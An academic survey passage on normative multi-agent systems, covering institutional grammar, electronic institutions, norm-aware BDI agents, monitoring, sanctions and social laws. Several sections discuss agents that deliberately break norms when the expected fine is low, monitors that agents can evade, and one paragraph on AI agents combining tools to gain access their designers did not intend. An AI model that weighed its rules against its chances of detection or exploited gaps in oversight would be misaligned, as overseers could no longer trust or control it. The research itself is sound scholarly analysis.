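| Activation condition | The officer observes a violation or someone makes the officer aware of one |
| Or else | None |

Crawford and Ostrom would call the statement a norm and not a rule because it has no "or else". It would become a rule if it added that an officer who fails to act loses a week's pay.

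Frantz's software can split a statement like this into simpler ones, here four, because there are two alternative conditions and two actions. With the coding in the table, however, two of the four wrongly require the officer to fine the violator "to the authority", when only the report goes there. Frantz's notation can pair each action with its own objects, but the person coding the text has to notice the problem.

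The grammar also covers constitutive statements. In "The market board consists of five members", the board is the constituted entity, "consists of" is the constitutive function and the five members are the constituting property. According to the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), every constitutive statement has a context, even if the text leaves it implicit, and some have an "or else". For example, the market could make the decisions of a board with only four members void, even if no one has broken a rule. The software produces tables and diagrams for people who study institutions, so an engineer would still have to translate its output into a logic that can derive duties.

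### Institutions as software

Real fish auctions were one of the first models for institutions in software. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (De Vos, 2025) traces the approach to Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis, and a case study from the same year concerns the auction in Blanes, on Spain's Costa Brava. Researchers call the resulting systems electronic institutions. Designers use a tool called ISLANDER to specify their roles, scenes and permitted messages. A scene is a conversation with a fixed protocol, and a graph of scenes shows which ones agents in each role can enter next.

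In the scene for settling accounts, a buyer can ask an accountant to update her credit, and the accountant accepts or refuses. She can also ask for a statement, receive a list of goods and prices, and pay. The designer can declare two roles incompatible, so that, for example, an agent may never both make deals and settle them, and may not be a buyer and a seller at the same time. Another program, AMELI, runs the specification. Each agent communicates through an intermediary called a governor, which blocks any message the scene does not allow at that point.

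Organisation models describe the group rather than its conversations. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) reviews two of them, Moise and OperA. Moise began with roles, groups and the links between them. Its successor, Moise+, added a functional layer that divides the organisation's goals among its members and a deontic layer that specifies the goals each role must or may pursue. OperA keeps the organisation's roles and objectives separate from the agents that fill the roles. An agent takes on a role by accepting a "social contract", so the organisation can replace a member without rewriting its rules.

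InstAL, a language that De Vos helped to develop, starts from norms and computes how the state of the institution changes. The state is a set of institutional facts, including powers, permissions, obligations with deadlines, and facts such as who owns what. An engineer writes rules of the following form:

`raiseHand(B) generates bid(B) if open;`

When Ana raises her hand, the program checks whether the auction is open and whether she currently has the power to make this bid. If so, a bid occurs at the same moment. If she has the power but no permission, the program also generates a violation. Other rules specify which facts an event starts or ends, and most facts then persist until another event ends them. A compiler translates the rules into answer set programming, so a solver can calculate every state that follows from a series of events.

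Small choices in these rules have legal consequences. In De Vos's example, a sale creates requests for payment and delivery only if the institution has granted the relevant power, the seller has the goods and the buyer has the money. A separate rule creates a contract whenever a sale event occurs, without any of these conditions. If the buyer had no money, the program would therefore record a contract but create no request for payment or delivery. To make the contract depend on a valid sale, an engineer would have to attach it to the institutional event rather than the observed one.

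### Forbidden acts and void acts

ISLANDER uses regimentation, meaning that an agent in one of its institutions cannot break the protocol, whereas InstAL allows violations and records them. Researchers disagree about which approach is better. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (ed. Villata, 2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan write that regimentation greatly reduces agents' autonomy. A designer can regiment a norm by building it into the agents' own decision-making, by ignoring forbidden actions, or by undoing their effects.

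Whether to prevent a violation or sanction it depends partly on whether the act is physical or institutional. A fish auction house can easily prevent bids after closing time, because a raised hand is a bid only if the rules make it one. A hand raised late has no effect, so the house needs no sanction. But the rules cannot stop a thief from carrying off a crate of hake, because that is a physical act.

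Even when an institution can void an act, doing so may be unfair to others. Suppose an auctioneer sells Ana a crate of fish for less than the seller's minimum price. If the auctioneer had no power to sell at that price, the sale is void and Ana loses fish she bought in good faith. If he had the power but not the permission, she keeps the fish and the auction house can punish him. The designer can choose between these outcomes only if the system represents power and permission separately.

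Removing someone's institutional power may also leave their physical ability to act intact. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models an owner who gives a broker goods to sell on the owner's behalf. It represents what people can physically do as a Petri net, a diagram in which an action can occur only when all its inputs hold tokens. Selling requires tokens for the owner's instruction, the broker's active mandate and the goods. A separate list records everyone's powers and duties, and each action updates both the net and the list.

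The model shows three ways for the two layers to come apart:

- The broker sells the goods but keeps the power to sell them, although there is nothing left to sell.
- The broker goes bankrupt before selling. He loses the power to sell but still has the goods, so he can hand them to a customer.
- A creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell. The broker still has a duty to sell them, which he can no longer fulfil.

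In the bankruptcy case, none of the listed rules cancels the broker's duty to sell. If the owner had already given the instruction, the broker is still obliged and able to sell but no longer has the power to do so. The model also leaves open whether a sale without power transfers ownership, because its updates take effect regardless of who acts.

Marino and colleagues apply the same analysis to AI agents that use software tools. An agent authorized to use several tools for a task may combine their effects to gain access the designers did not intend, and they cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform. An agent can also receive a task without the tool connections it needs, like the broker whose goods are gone.

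### Recognising institutional acts in the physical world

A program in an electronic auction receives each bid as a message that identifies the sender and the item. A robot in a market hall receives camera images instead. No sensor detects bids directly, so to tell whether a moving arm is a bid, the robot must recognise both the gesture and the circumstances that make it count as one.

Tomic and colleagues describe an institution by its roles, actions, artifacts and norms, and a physical setting by its agents, behaviours and objects. A grounding links the two. For children playing football in a meadow, the grounding might assign the role of goalkeeper to Tom and make two trees count as goalposts. The same institution can regulate a match between robots under a different grounding.

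In one trading example, a humanoid robot buys a battery from a seller, Sally. The robot gives her cash, she takes it, and then she gives the robot the battery. Giving counts as paying when the buyer gives cash, and as delivering goods when the seller gives the battery. In a second version, Sally hands back cash instead of the battery. The physical behaviours are the same, but the program classifies this sequence as a violation of the norms of trade because cash does not count as the goods. If a camera system misidentified the cash as a battery, the program would approve the exchange.

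Before the agents start, the program checks that each one can do what its role requires. In a game the researchers ran with real robots, a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher chases the runner. One robot could follow another player but could not go to a chosen spot, so it could be the catcher but not the runner. To replace the other robot with a child, the researchers only had to change who held the role of runner.

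They define the problem of recognizing roles, acts and artifacts from observed behaviour, but they leave it open. They assigned the roles in advance, and the catcher followed the runner using radio tags in the floor and a tag reader, which a child could wear in a special shoe. Their verification method assumes that the program already knows what each agent did and which object it used.

### Rules about making rules

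Institutions also regulate the people who write their rules. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) distinguishes what rule-makers should enact from what they can enact. Higher-level norms determine what they should enact. For example, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights constrains EU directives, which constrain national laws. A government that passes a law contrary to a directive has still made a law, but it may face a fine or have the law annulled. What rule-makers can enact depends on their power, so a government that skips the required vote has not made a law.

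Higher-level norms tend to use more abstract terms. For example, a national law may require companies to store communications data, while a human rights charter protects private and family life. King's program compares them using counts-as rules, which connect the concrete duty to the abstract concept in a given context. When the program finds a conflict, it can search for the smallest set of additions, deletions and changes to the lower-level rules that would resolve the conflict. King notes that rule-makers and judges will reach the same answers only if they use the same rules, including unwritten interpretations of the concepts.

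The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "secondary rules" for rules about changing rules. King writes them as counts-as rules too, so that a majority vote for a change counts as enacting it. Such a vote can change the counts-as rules themselves and so affect which later votes are valid.

Repealing a power to make laws retroactively can undo laws already made under it. In an example from King, Dignum and Jonker, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then repeals the monarch's power to make laws, with effect from a date before the decree. The decree no longer counts as an enactment, so the duty to paint fences no longer applies even to the period before the repeal, and a fine for a brown fence would lose its legal basis.

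Some changes to the law are valid only if they would not have certain effects. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights prevents states from criminalising past conduct. To decide whether a retroactive change is valid, a program must first work out how the change would affect the legal status of past acts. If it would make someone a criminal for an act that was legal at the time, a vote for the change does not count as changing the law.

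## Agents that reason about whether to comply

The logics described so far determine which duties an agent has. A belief-desire-intention agent must also decide what to do about them. In the original model, its goals come from its own desires. Norms add an external motivation that may conflict with those desires. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, therefore represent obligations, norms and desires explicitly and keep them separate from goals. An agent built this way can know that it must buy a ticket without having adopted the goal of buying one.

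### One decision cycle

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use the example of an agent travelling to work. It can walk if the office is close, drive if it has a car, use a ride-sharing service or take public transport. One norm applies: passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The engineer turns this norm into a small goal with three possible plans, which are to violate the norm, to comply by buying a ticket, and to do nothing because the norm does not apply. Suppose the agent has no car and cares about the environment. Its decision cycle runs as follows:

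1. Perceive: the office is too far away to walk, which leaves ride-sharing and the train.
2. Recognise the norms that apply: the ticket norm covers the train but not ride-sharing.
3. Detach the obligation: if the agent takes the train, it must have a ticket. The engineer links the norm to the travel plan at a point where the agent can still buy one.
4. Weigh the obligation against other goals: on the example's scale, ride-sharing costs 3, a ticket 1 and the expected fine 1.5, which allows for the chance of not being caught. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how willing it is to pay for public goods.
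5. Choose a plan: the train is slower, but the agent gives it credit for being sustainable and treats the two options as equally fast. The train is also cheaper. With a factor of 0.5, the agent buys a ticket. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as more expensive than the fine, so the agent travels without one.
6. Record the result: if the agent has no ticket, it stores the belief that it has violated the norm.

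Winikoff and colleagues focus on how an agent chooses a plan. Contrary-to-duty obligations depend on the agent recognising that a norm has been violated. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a module called AORTA that creates a belief about a violation as soon as the agent becomes aware of it, and this belief can then trigger another norm or plan.

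The norm can also change how the agent travels. An agent that does not know about the norm treats the train as free and travels without a ticket, while one that knows about it may find that driving costs less than either the ticket or the fine, and take the car. The outcome depends on which consequences the engineer includes in the comparison. In the example, the plan to violate the norm is labelled "reputation loss", but the label has no effect because the agent compares plans only by speed and cost.

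Prohibitions on a state of affairs are harder to handle, because agents written in the usual programming languages do not predict what state a plan will lead to. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the state, for instance by replacing "do not be on the train without a ticket" with "do not board without a ticket". For the hospital robot, this would turn the night ban into a ban on entering the ward after 22:00, which would allow a robot that entered at 21:55 to stay all night.

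### The BOID architecture

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives obligations their own component alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of conditional rules of the form a ↪ w, meaning "given a, conclude w". Intentions are decisions the agent has already made.

The agent starts with a set of observations W, which no rule can override, and builds up a set of conclusions E. A rule a ↪ w is applicable if a is in E and ¬w is not. A function ρ gives every rule a number, and the applicable rule with the lowest number fires first:

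E₀ = W, and Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ ∪ {w})

Here w is the conclusion of the rule that fires, and Th adds everything that follows logically. After each step the agent returns to the rules with the lowest numbers, since the new conclusion may make one of them applicable. It stops when no rule can add anything.

The rules are numbered so that all the rules in one component come before all the rules in another. Four letters can therefore describe a type of agent by giving the order of its components. A BIOD agent applies its belief rules first, then its rules for intentions, obligations and desires. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that begin with beliefs, because any other order allows wishful thinking. For example, if an agent's desires came before its beliefs, and it wanted a long holiday but could not get time off work, it would conclude that it was going on holiday.

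An agent is social if its obligations take priority over its desires, and selfish if its desires take priority. If its intentions take priority over both, it is "simple-minded", or stable. A stable agent that has decided to go to the cinema still goes when it learns that it ought to visit its mother, unless it reconsiders. A social agent that is also stable can therefore violate a norm because of an earlier decision.

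Their main example is an agent who intends to go to a conference and ought not to overspend. It can afford an expensive flight with a cheap hotel, or a cheap flight with a better hotel. It wants the better hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The rules are:

- Belief: ⊤ ↪ ExpensiveFlight
- Belief: ¬Overspend ↪ CheapHotel ∧ ExpensiveFlight
- Belief: ¬Overspend ↪ ¬CheapHotel ∧ ¬ExpensiveFlight
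- Intention: ⊤ ↪ Conference
- Obligation: Conference ↪ ¬Overspend
- Desire: ⊤ ↪ ¬CheapHotel

| Step | BIOD (social) | BIDO (selfish) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief adds ExpensiveFlight | Belief adds ExpensiveFlight |
| 2 | Intention adds Conference | Intention adds Conference |
| 3 | Obligation adds ¬Overspend | Desire adds ¬CheapHotel |
| 4 | Belief adds CheapHotel | No belief rule applies |
| Hotel | Cheap | Better |

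In the BIOD agent, the obligation makes the belief about the cheap hotel applicable, and the conclusion drawn from that belief blocks the desire for a better hotel. The BIDO agent applies the desire before the obligation can have this effect.

Broersen and colleagues end the selfish agent's calculation there. But by their own definition, the obligation should still apply, because nothing in E contradicts ¬Overspend. The agent would then conclude that it has an expensive flight and a better hotel and is not overspending. The engineer can prevent this by adding a belief that an expensive flight and a better hotel together amount to overspending. The final set then contains Overspend but omits the violated obligation, as constrained output does in input/output logic. A program therefore has to detect the violation separately.

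Some decisions require the agent to compare complete outcomes. Suppose Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and cannot do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable, so he needs to consider this duty before choosing. A fuller version of BOID works out every consequence of each choice, selects one set of conclusions and passes it to a planner. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select the set, including choosing at random, and acknowledge that all of them have drawbacks.

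The four-letter types are also coarse. In a social agent, every obligation outranks every desire, however minor the obligation. If the hospital encodes delivering urgent medicine as a desire, a social robot will always obey the night ban, and a selfish one will break it even to deliver linen. To get sensible behaviour, the engineer has to encode the medicine delivery as an obligation and rank it above the ban, which brings back the problem of ranking individual norms.

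### Filtering actions and ranking violations

In NoA, an architecture from the same period (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003), obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. An obligation can therefore lead the agent to start an activity it had no desire to begin. According to Yan and colleagues, the original NoA agent discards any action that would violate a norm it has adopted. A later extension marks such actions instead and lets the agent decide whether to perform them.

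Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, also use norms as a filter. Their robots collect nuclear waste on a grid, and each has a protected zone of three-by-three squares. The norms limit how far two zones may overlap. Each robot makes the move it ranks highest among those the norms permit, so it never deliberately violates a norm, however much waste it could collect by doing so.

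Other designs rank violations. An agent in the ν-BDI architecture marks each step of a plan with the constraints that norms impose on it, and chooses the plan that violates them least. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes N-2APL, a programming language whose agents also consider deadlines and sanctions. An N-2APL agent violates a norm and accepts the sanction if, for example, complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal.

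BOID's social agents include the BIOD type, which keeps to its earlier decisions even when they conflict with an obligation. Yan and colleagues are therefore wrong that the social agents always fulfil their obligations, which is their reason for grouping these agents with the filters.

*BIO Logical Agents* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2007) rebuilds BOID's agent types in defeasible logic. It defines a social agent as one whose obligations prevail over its intentions, and shows that this either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. Part of the difficulty is probably that obligations can conflict with the side effects of an intention. Suppose the robot intends to take the shortest route to the pharmacy, which runs through the ward. The night ban can defeat the conclusion that the robot should be in the ward without defeating its intention to take that route. To comply,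 the robot must work out which intentions to give up, and it may have to consider many combinations.

With defeasible logic, an engineer can change the type of agent without rewriting its rules. The reasoner DR-DEVICE-M reads the agent types from separate files. Alechina and colleagues point out that such reasoners can draw conclusions about norms for an agent but do not provide everything needed to program one.

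### Agents that sanction one another

An agent that can recognise its own violations can also recognise those of others. Yan and colleagues argue that such an agent must also be able to tell whether another agent has complied, decide which sanction suits the situation, and apply it. They describe a broader process in which agents keep a record of sanctions, check whether these worked, and revise the norms accordingly.

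The language NPL(s) stores sanctions separately from norms. In one example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine. The fine can give Bob a duty to collect it within two seconds, and if he fails, another rule removes him from the system. If Alice misses the deadline during an emergency, the program still records the unfulfilled obligation but creates no fine.

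This differs from the hospital's emergency permission, which lifts the ban itself. Under NPL(s), the other agents can see that Alice broke the norm and why nobody punished her. But somebody has to write each excuse in advance. The rule for Bob contains none, so he loses his place even if an emergency prevented him from collecting the fine. In another architecture, n-BDI, agents always reward compliance and punish violation, so no excuse can prevent punishment.

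### The case for deliberate violation

The main argument for agents that can break norms is that rule-makers cannot foresee every situation. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) discusses a park that uses bollards to keep out vehicles. An engineer could correctly prove that no vehicle will ever enter, but the proof would cover only the situations in the model. If someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards stop the ambulance, and a ban meant to protect people in the park endangers one of them.

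Bench-Capon and Modgil propose that agents should reason about the values that norms serve. In their example, a driver in Britain, where the law requires driving on the left, comes up behind a stationary obstruction while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The values at stake are progress and safety, and the driver has these options:

- Continue or slow down: the driver obeys the law but hits the obstruction.
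- Stop: the driver obeys the law and is safe, but makes no progress.
- Change lane: the driver breaks the law. If the other car stops, the driver gets past. If it continues or merely slows down, they collide head-on.
- Mount the pavement: the driver breaks the law and may hit pedestrians.

A driver who ranks safety above progress stops behind an obstruction and waits until the other lane is clear. Changing lane then allows progress at no risk, so the driver should do it even though it is illegal, rather than keep waiting or mount the pavement. An agent that discarded every illegal action would stay behind the obstruction.

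An engineer could add an exception for obstructions, as the hospital did for emergencies. Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that no list of exceptions is ever complete. When no exception on the list covers a case, an agent that knows the purpose of a norm can work out an answer, which can then become a new exception.

However, an agent that reasons about values also relies on a model that somebody wrote in advance. The driver can consider pedestrians only because the model includes them. If the bollard controller cannot represent a heart attack, it has no reason to let the ambulance in, whatever its values. Freedom to violate norms helps only when the agent knows more about the situation than the norms account for.

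The argument is stronger for norm conflicts, such as the one between the night ban and the delivery duty. If the robot discards every forbidden action, it stays outside and violates the delivery duty, even when entering would be the less serious violation. Letting it weigh the two violations and choose the less serious one sacrifices nothing, because it cannot comply with both norms.

### What happens to guarantees

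The objection to deliberate violation is that it weakens what a designer can guarantee. If an agent discards all forbidden actions, the designer can prove it will never perform one, at least in the situations the model covers. Guarantees for an agent that weighs norms are more limited. According to Alechina and colleagues, N-2APL agents provably commit to plans that achieve their most important goals and obligations on time while respecting their most important prohibitions. The proof does not cover lower-ranked prohibitions. It also relies on strong assumptions, which Winikoff and colleagues list. The agent must know the priority of every goal and sanction and exactly how long each plan takes, and one important goal must outweigh any number of lesser ones.

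The same mechanism that lets an agent break a norm in an emergency also lets the commuting agent dodge its fare. Only the agent's preferences distinguish the two cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that agents need a morally acceptable ranking of values, and suggest deriving one from court decisions, fables and parables. But several rankings may be acceptable. In their example, an ant has promised to pay a grasshopper for singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant can keep its promise and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve, and they think either choice is justifiable. Two well-designed agents could therefore respond differently to the same norm, and a regulator who knew only the norm could not predict what either would do.

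Sanctions do not remove this uncertainty. A heavy fine deters fare dodging, but Bench-Capon and Modgil note that the threat of punishment also discourages justified violations. A designer can instead make violation impossible for norms where a single breach would be disastrous and legitimate exceptions are very unlikely, and let the agent weigh the rest. The bollards show the risk of putting a norm in the wrong group.

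### Small tests and hand-written knowledge

Researchers have tested these architectures mostly on examples. Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in the logic programming language Prolog and ran it on the conflicts in their paper. Kollingbaum and Norman applied NoA to automated business transactions, and Yan and colleagues applied their design to a production system. Winikoff and colleagues implemented the commuting example in Jason, a widely used language for belief-desire-intention agents. Their agent could buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one or switch to driving, but they left a larger system and measurements of running time to future work. These examples show that a design can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often an agent that can break norms makes better decisions than one that cannot.

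The 2013 survey by Alechina and colleagues found a similar problem in tools that check sets of norms for conflicts. Researchers had tried the tools on fairly realistic but small cases, and it was unclear how well they would handle the workload of real users.

Larger tests are laborious because engineers must write so much knowledge by hand. For the commuting agent, they have to write the travel plans, the three plans for the ticket norm, the point at which one triggers the other, the consequences of every option and the preferences among them. They also have to estimate the expected fine. Small changes are then easy. For instance, exempting young children from the norm only requires changing the definition of a paying passenger. But a rule about concession tickets needs another norm with four plans of its own.

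Winikoff and colleagues expect that a program could generate much of the code, though not the preferences. It could also find the places where a plan might violate a norm, but only if engineers first described the effects of every action, and they doubt that this would be worth the effort. Agents that learn their behaviour from experience need fewer hand-written plans, but they lack explicit steps to which an engineer can attach a norm.

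## Monitoring, sanctions and the design of norms

The commuting agent buys a ticket only if the expected fine is large enough, and the expected fine depends on how often inspectors check. The designer of a normative system can decide which norms to adopt, what to monitor and how heavily to punish violations, but usually cannot control how the agents reason.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor reads the sequence of events or states that a system goes through and decides whether an agent has violated a norm. If an electronic institution blocks every forbidden message, there are no violations to detect. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) considers conditional norms with deadlines. A prohibition (c, P(φ), d) or an obligation (c, O(φ), d) comes into force when c becomes true. An agent violates the prohibition if φ becomes true before d does,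 and the obligation if d becomes true before φ does. A program can check such a norm in one pass through the sequence, storing only whether the norm is in force.

The monitor applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests to each state. It cannot distinguish two runs that give the same results at every step. It reports a violation if every run it cannot distinguish from the actual one violates the norm, and compliance if none of them does. Otherwise its verdict is undefined.

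In one example, a ring road has a speed limit of 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. A car at position 2 travels at 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the camera there detects only speeds above 70.

| Speed at position 2 | Camera reading | Actual conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Not above 70 | Complies | Undefined |
| 70 mph | Not above 70 | Violates | Undefined |
| 80 mph | Above 70 | Violates | Violation |

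The camera misses the driver at 70, and it also cannot confirm that the driver at 60 complied.

A verdict can also be undefined because the run is not over. According to Alechina, Dastani and Logan's 2018 survey, a monitor that has observed the beginning of a run should report a violation only if no continuation could satisfy the norm. A robot that has not delivered urgent medicine ten minutes after the order has neither met nor violated the delivery duty, but after thirty-one minutes it has violated the duty. A general method turns any formula of linear temporal logic into a monitor that gives its verdict as early as possible, but the size of the monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Conditional norms with deadlines are less expressive but take much less computation to check.

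Some monitors also intervene. The survey describes truncation automata, which halt a program when it attempts a forbidden action, and edit automata, which can also suppress an action or insert a missing one. In the hospital, an edit automaton could sound the warning when the robot fails to.

### Norm approximation

A designer who can't afford a better monitor can change the norm instead. Alechina and colleagues approximate the original norm with one that uses only conditions the monitor can check and is violated only when the original is. The best approximation misses the fewest violations of the original norm.

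They build it by replacing each part of the norm with an approximation that resolves the monitor's uncertainty in the agent's favour. The inner approximation of a formula is true only where the monitor can be sure the formula is true, and the outer approximation is true wherever the monitor cannot rule the formula out. A prohibition uses the inner approximation for its condition and the conduct it forbids, and the outer approximation for its deadline. An obligation uses the inner approximation for its condition and deadline, and the outer approximation for what it requires.

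On the ring road, the ban on driving at 70 or 80 becomes a ban on driving faster than 70. The camera can enforce this ban perfectly and will never flag a driver who kept to 60. But a driver who knows that the limit is now 70 in practice can drive at 70 without risking a sanction. Alechina and colleagues therefore want both the agents and the designer to know which norm is actually enforced, and the designer has to judge whether traffic at 70 is safe enough.

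The choice of equipment also affects which norm is enforced. A few accurate cameras enforce the true limit in a few places, while many cheap ones enforce a higher limit along more of the road. In another of the paper's examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper. It can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but a lecturer could pass that check with useless comments.

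The method takes exponential time in the worst case. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no other method can avoid this, because some norms have only exponentially long approximations.

### When a sanction deters

Suppose an agent gains g by violating a norm, the monitor detects the violation with probability p, and a detected violation costs the agent s on average. Compared with complying, violating is worth g − p × s. An agent that cares only about this average has no reason to violate the norm if

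p × s ≥ g

If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent, so a designer would want some margin.

For the commuting agent, g is the ticket price of 1 and p × s is the expected fine of 1.5, which could come from a fine of 15 and inspections on one trip in ten. If the company halves the number of inspections, the expected fine falls to 0.75 and the agent saves money by travelling without a ticket. To deter it again, the company must raise the fine to at least 20 or inspect at least one trip in fifteen.

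Agents also differ in what they gain from breaking a norm. If the commuting agent counted the ticket at double its price, deterring it would take a fine of at least 20 even at the original inspection rate. In an open system, the designer does not know these preferences, and the agents may misjudge how often inspections happen.

Raising the sanction doesn't always help. The driver at 70 mph has no chance of being detected, so no fine can deter him. False accusations also weaken deterrence. If the monitor wrongly punishes compliant agents with probability q, a compliant agent expects to lose q × s, and the condition becomes (p − q) × s ≥ g. With a fine of 15 and inspections on one trip in ten, wrongly fining 4% of paying passengers reduces the deterrent from 1.5 to 0.9, below the price of a ticket. Norm approximation avoids such errors, but every violation it misses lowers p.

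In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) doubt that penalties suit large open systems, where violations are hard to detect and penalties hard to impose across national borders. They prefer norms that agents have their own reasons to follow, but a designer cannot always find such norms, and some participants, such as computer viruses, will not respond to reasons.

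Agents could police one another, which may take fewer resources than a central authority. But punishing can leave the punisher worse off, and *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) reviews a model in which agents sometimes ignore violations they see for this reason. Another model obliges certain "defender" agents to monitor and sanction the rest, but the designer must then enforce that obligation too.

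### Social laws

Well-chosen norms can reduce the need for monitoring. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. Nobody can plan every robot's movements centrally, and negotiating at every encounter would waste time. If the robots all keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

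Banning all movement would also prevent collisions, so a good law has to leave the robots enough freedom. In the paper's formal model, a social law is a set of constraints (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where φ is true. The designer lists the focal states, the states an agent may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that takes it from one to the other whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to choose from.

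Shoham and Tennenholtz compare several traffic laws for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. Under the simplest, every robot moves constantly around one fixed loop that visits every cell. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a ten-by-ten grid a robot needs 99 moves to reach the cell directly behind it. A more complex law creates a network of one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and requires robots to sense their neighbours. Under this law, a robot that would need t time units alone can reach its goal in roughly t + 2n, so a trip across n cells takes about three times as long as on an empty grid. This result assumes that the grid is large and that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n.

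Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a problem of designing laws. Each clause of the puzzle, such as "x or y or not z", becomes a step that the agent must be able to take. The action for x completes the step only if the law bans the action for "not x", so any law that lets the agent complete every step also gives a solution to the puzzle. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if an agent's state divides into a small number of components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each one. A designer also has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work.

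A useful law can still forbid more than necessary. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2026) gives an example in which three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day contains six bans, two per factory. Three bans are enough if they forbid factory A to dump on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 3. No smaller law is useful, because the law must ban at least one action from each of the three possible disasters, and no two disasters share an action.

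Shi and Naumov also consider laws that permit some disasters but always leave someone responsible. Under one such law, the only ban is on factory A dumping on day 1. If the fish die on day 1, A has broken the law. If they die on another day, B and C are responsible because either could have prevented it by dumping on day 1. The factories gain room to negotiate, but a regulator who punishes B or C is punishing a factory that broke no rule. Finding the smallest law of either type is NP-hard, although known approximation algorithms can find reasonably small ones efficiently.

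Some objectives require norms that change as the system runs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a producer that can serve one of two customers at a time. If a fixed norm forbids serving one of them when both are waiting, that customer may never be served. If there is no norm, the producer may serve the same customer for ever. A norm that alternates between them solves the problem, but it needs a state that records whose turn it is. Deciding whether a suitable norm exists is EXPTIME-complete for norms of this kind and NP-complete for fixed norms.

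### Testing norms when some agents disobey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, following a given law may not be rational for all of them. Whoever designs the law therefore needs to know what happens if only some agents comply.

Model checking can test whether a set of norms would achieve its purpose if all or some of the agents complied. The designer describes the system as a graph of states and transitions, and writes the purpose as a formula in temporal logic. If all agents are assumed to comply, a program deletes every transition that the norms forbid and checks whether the formula is true of the remaining graph. For the branching-time logic CTL, this takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. If only some agents are expected to comply, the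 program deletes only those agents' forbidden transitions.

Ågotnes and colleagues apply the idea to four people at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three computers. One person needs the printer and a computer, another the printer and a scanner, a third a scanner and a computer, and the fourth only a scanner. The norm requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it all at their next turn. It is meant to ensure that everyone repeatedly gets everything they need.

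The norm achieves its purpose if Ann, Ben and at least one of Cas and Dee comply. Ann and Ben must both comply because either could keep the only printer forever. Cas or Dee must also comply because together they could keep both scanners and leave Ben without one.

Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a set of norms as the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating its purpose. Here the resilience is zero, because Ann alone can cause a failure. If Ann leaves the conference, it rises to one. If all four stay but each needs only a computer, it is two. Resilience does not reflect how likely each agent is to disobey, so the designer may learn more from knowing that the norms' success depends on Ann and Ben.

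Checking whether a given group's compliance is sufficient is easy if the purpose concerns every possible run, as it does here. Extra compliance only removes runs, so if the norm works when only that group complies, it also works when others comply too. The problem is co-NP-complete in general, because the purpose may be to keep some option open, and extra compliance can remove that option. *NORMC*, by Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes, describes a working model checker for such questions.

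Sanctions require a different test, because they leave the forbidden transitions in place. The 2018 survey describes logics that can express that agents cannot reach a bad state without incurring at least a specified set of sanctions. Checking such a claim is PSPACE-complete. The designer still has to compare those sanctions with what the agents would gain from reaching the bad state.

### Finding conflicts and learning new norms

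Before adding a norm, a designer should check whether it conflicts with existing ones. Santos and colleagues distinguish direct conflicts, in which norms give opposite instructions about the same behaviour, from indirect ones, which depend on how different behaviours are related. The hospital's duty to deliver medicine to the ward conflicts indirectly with its ban on entering the ward at night. A program can detect this conflict only if it is given the fact that delivering medicine to the ward involves entering it.

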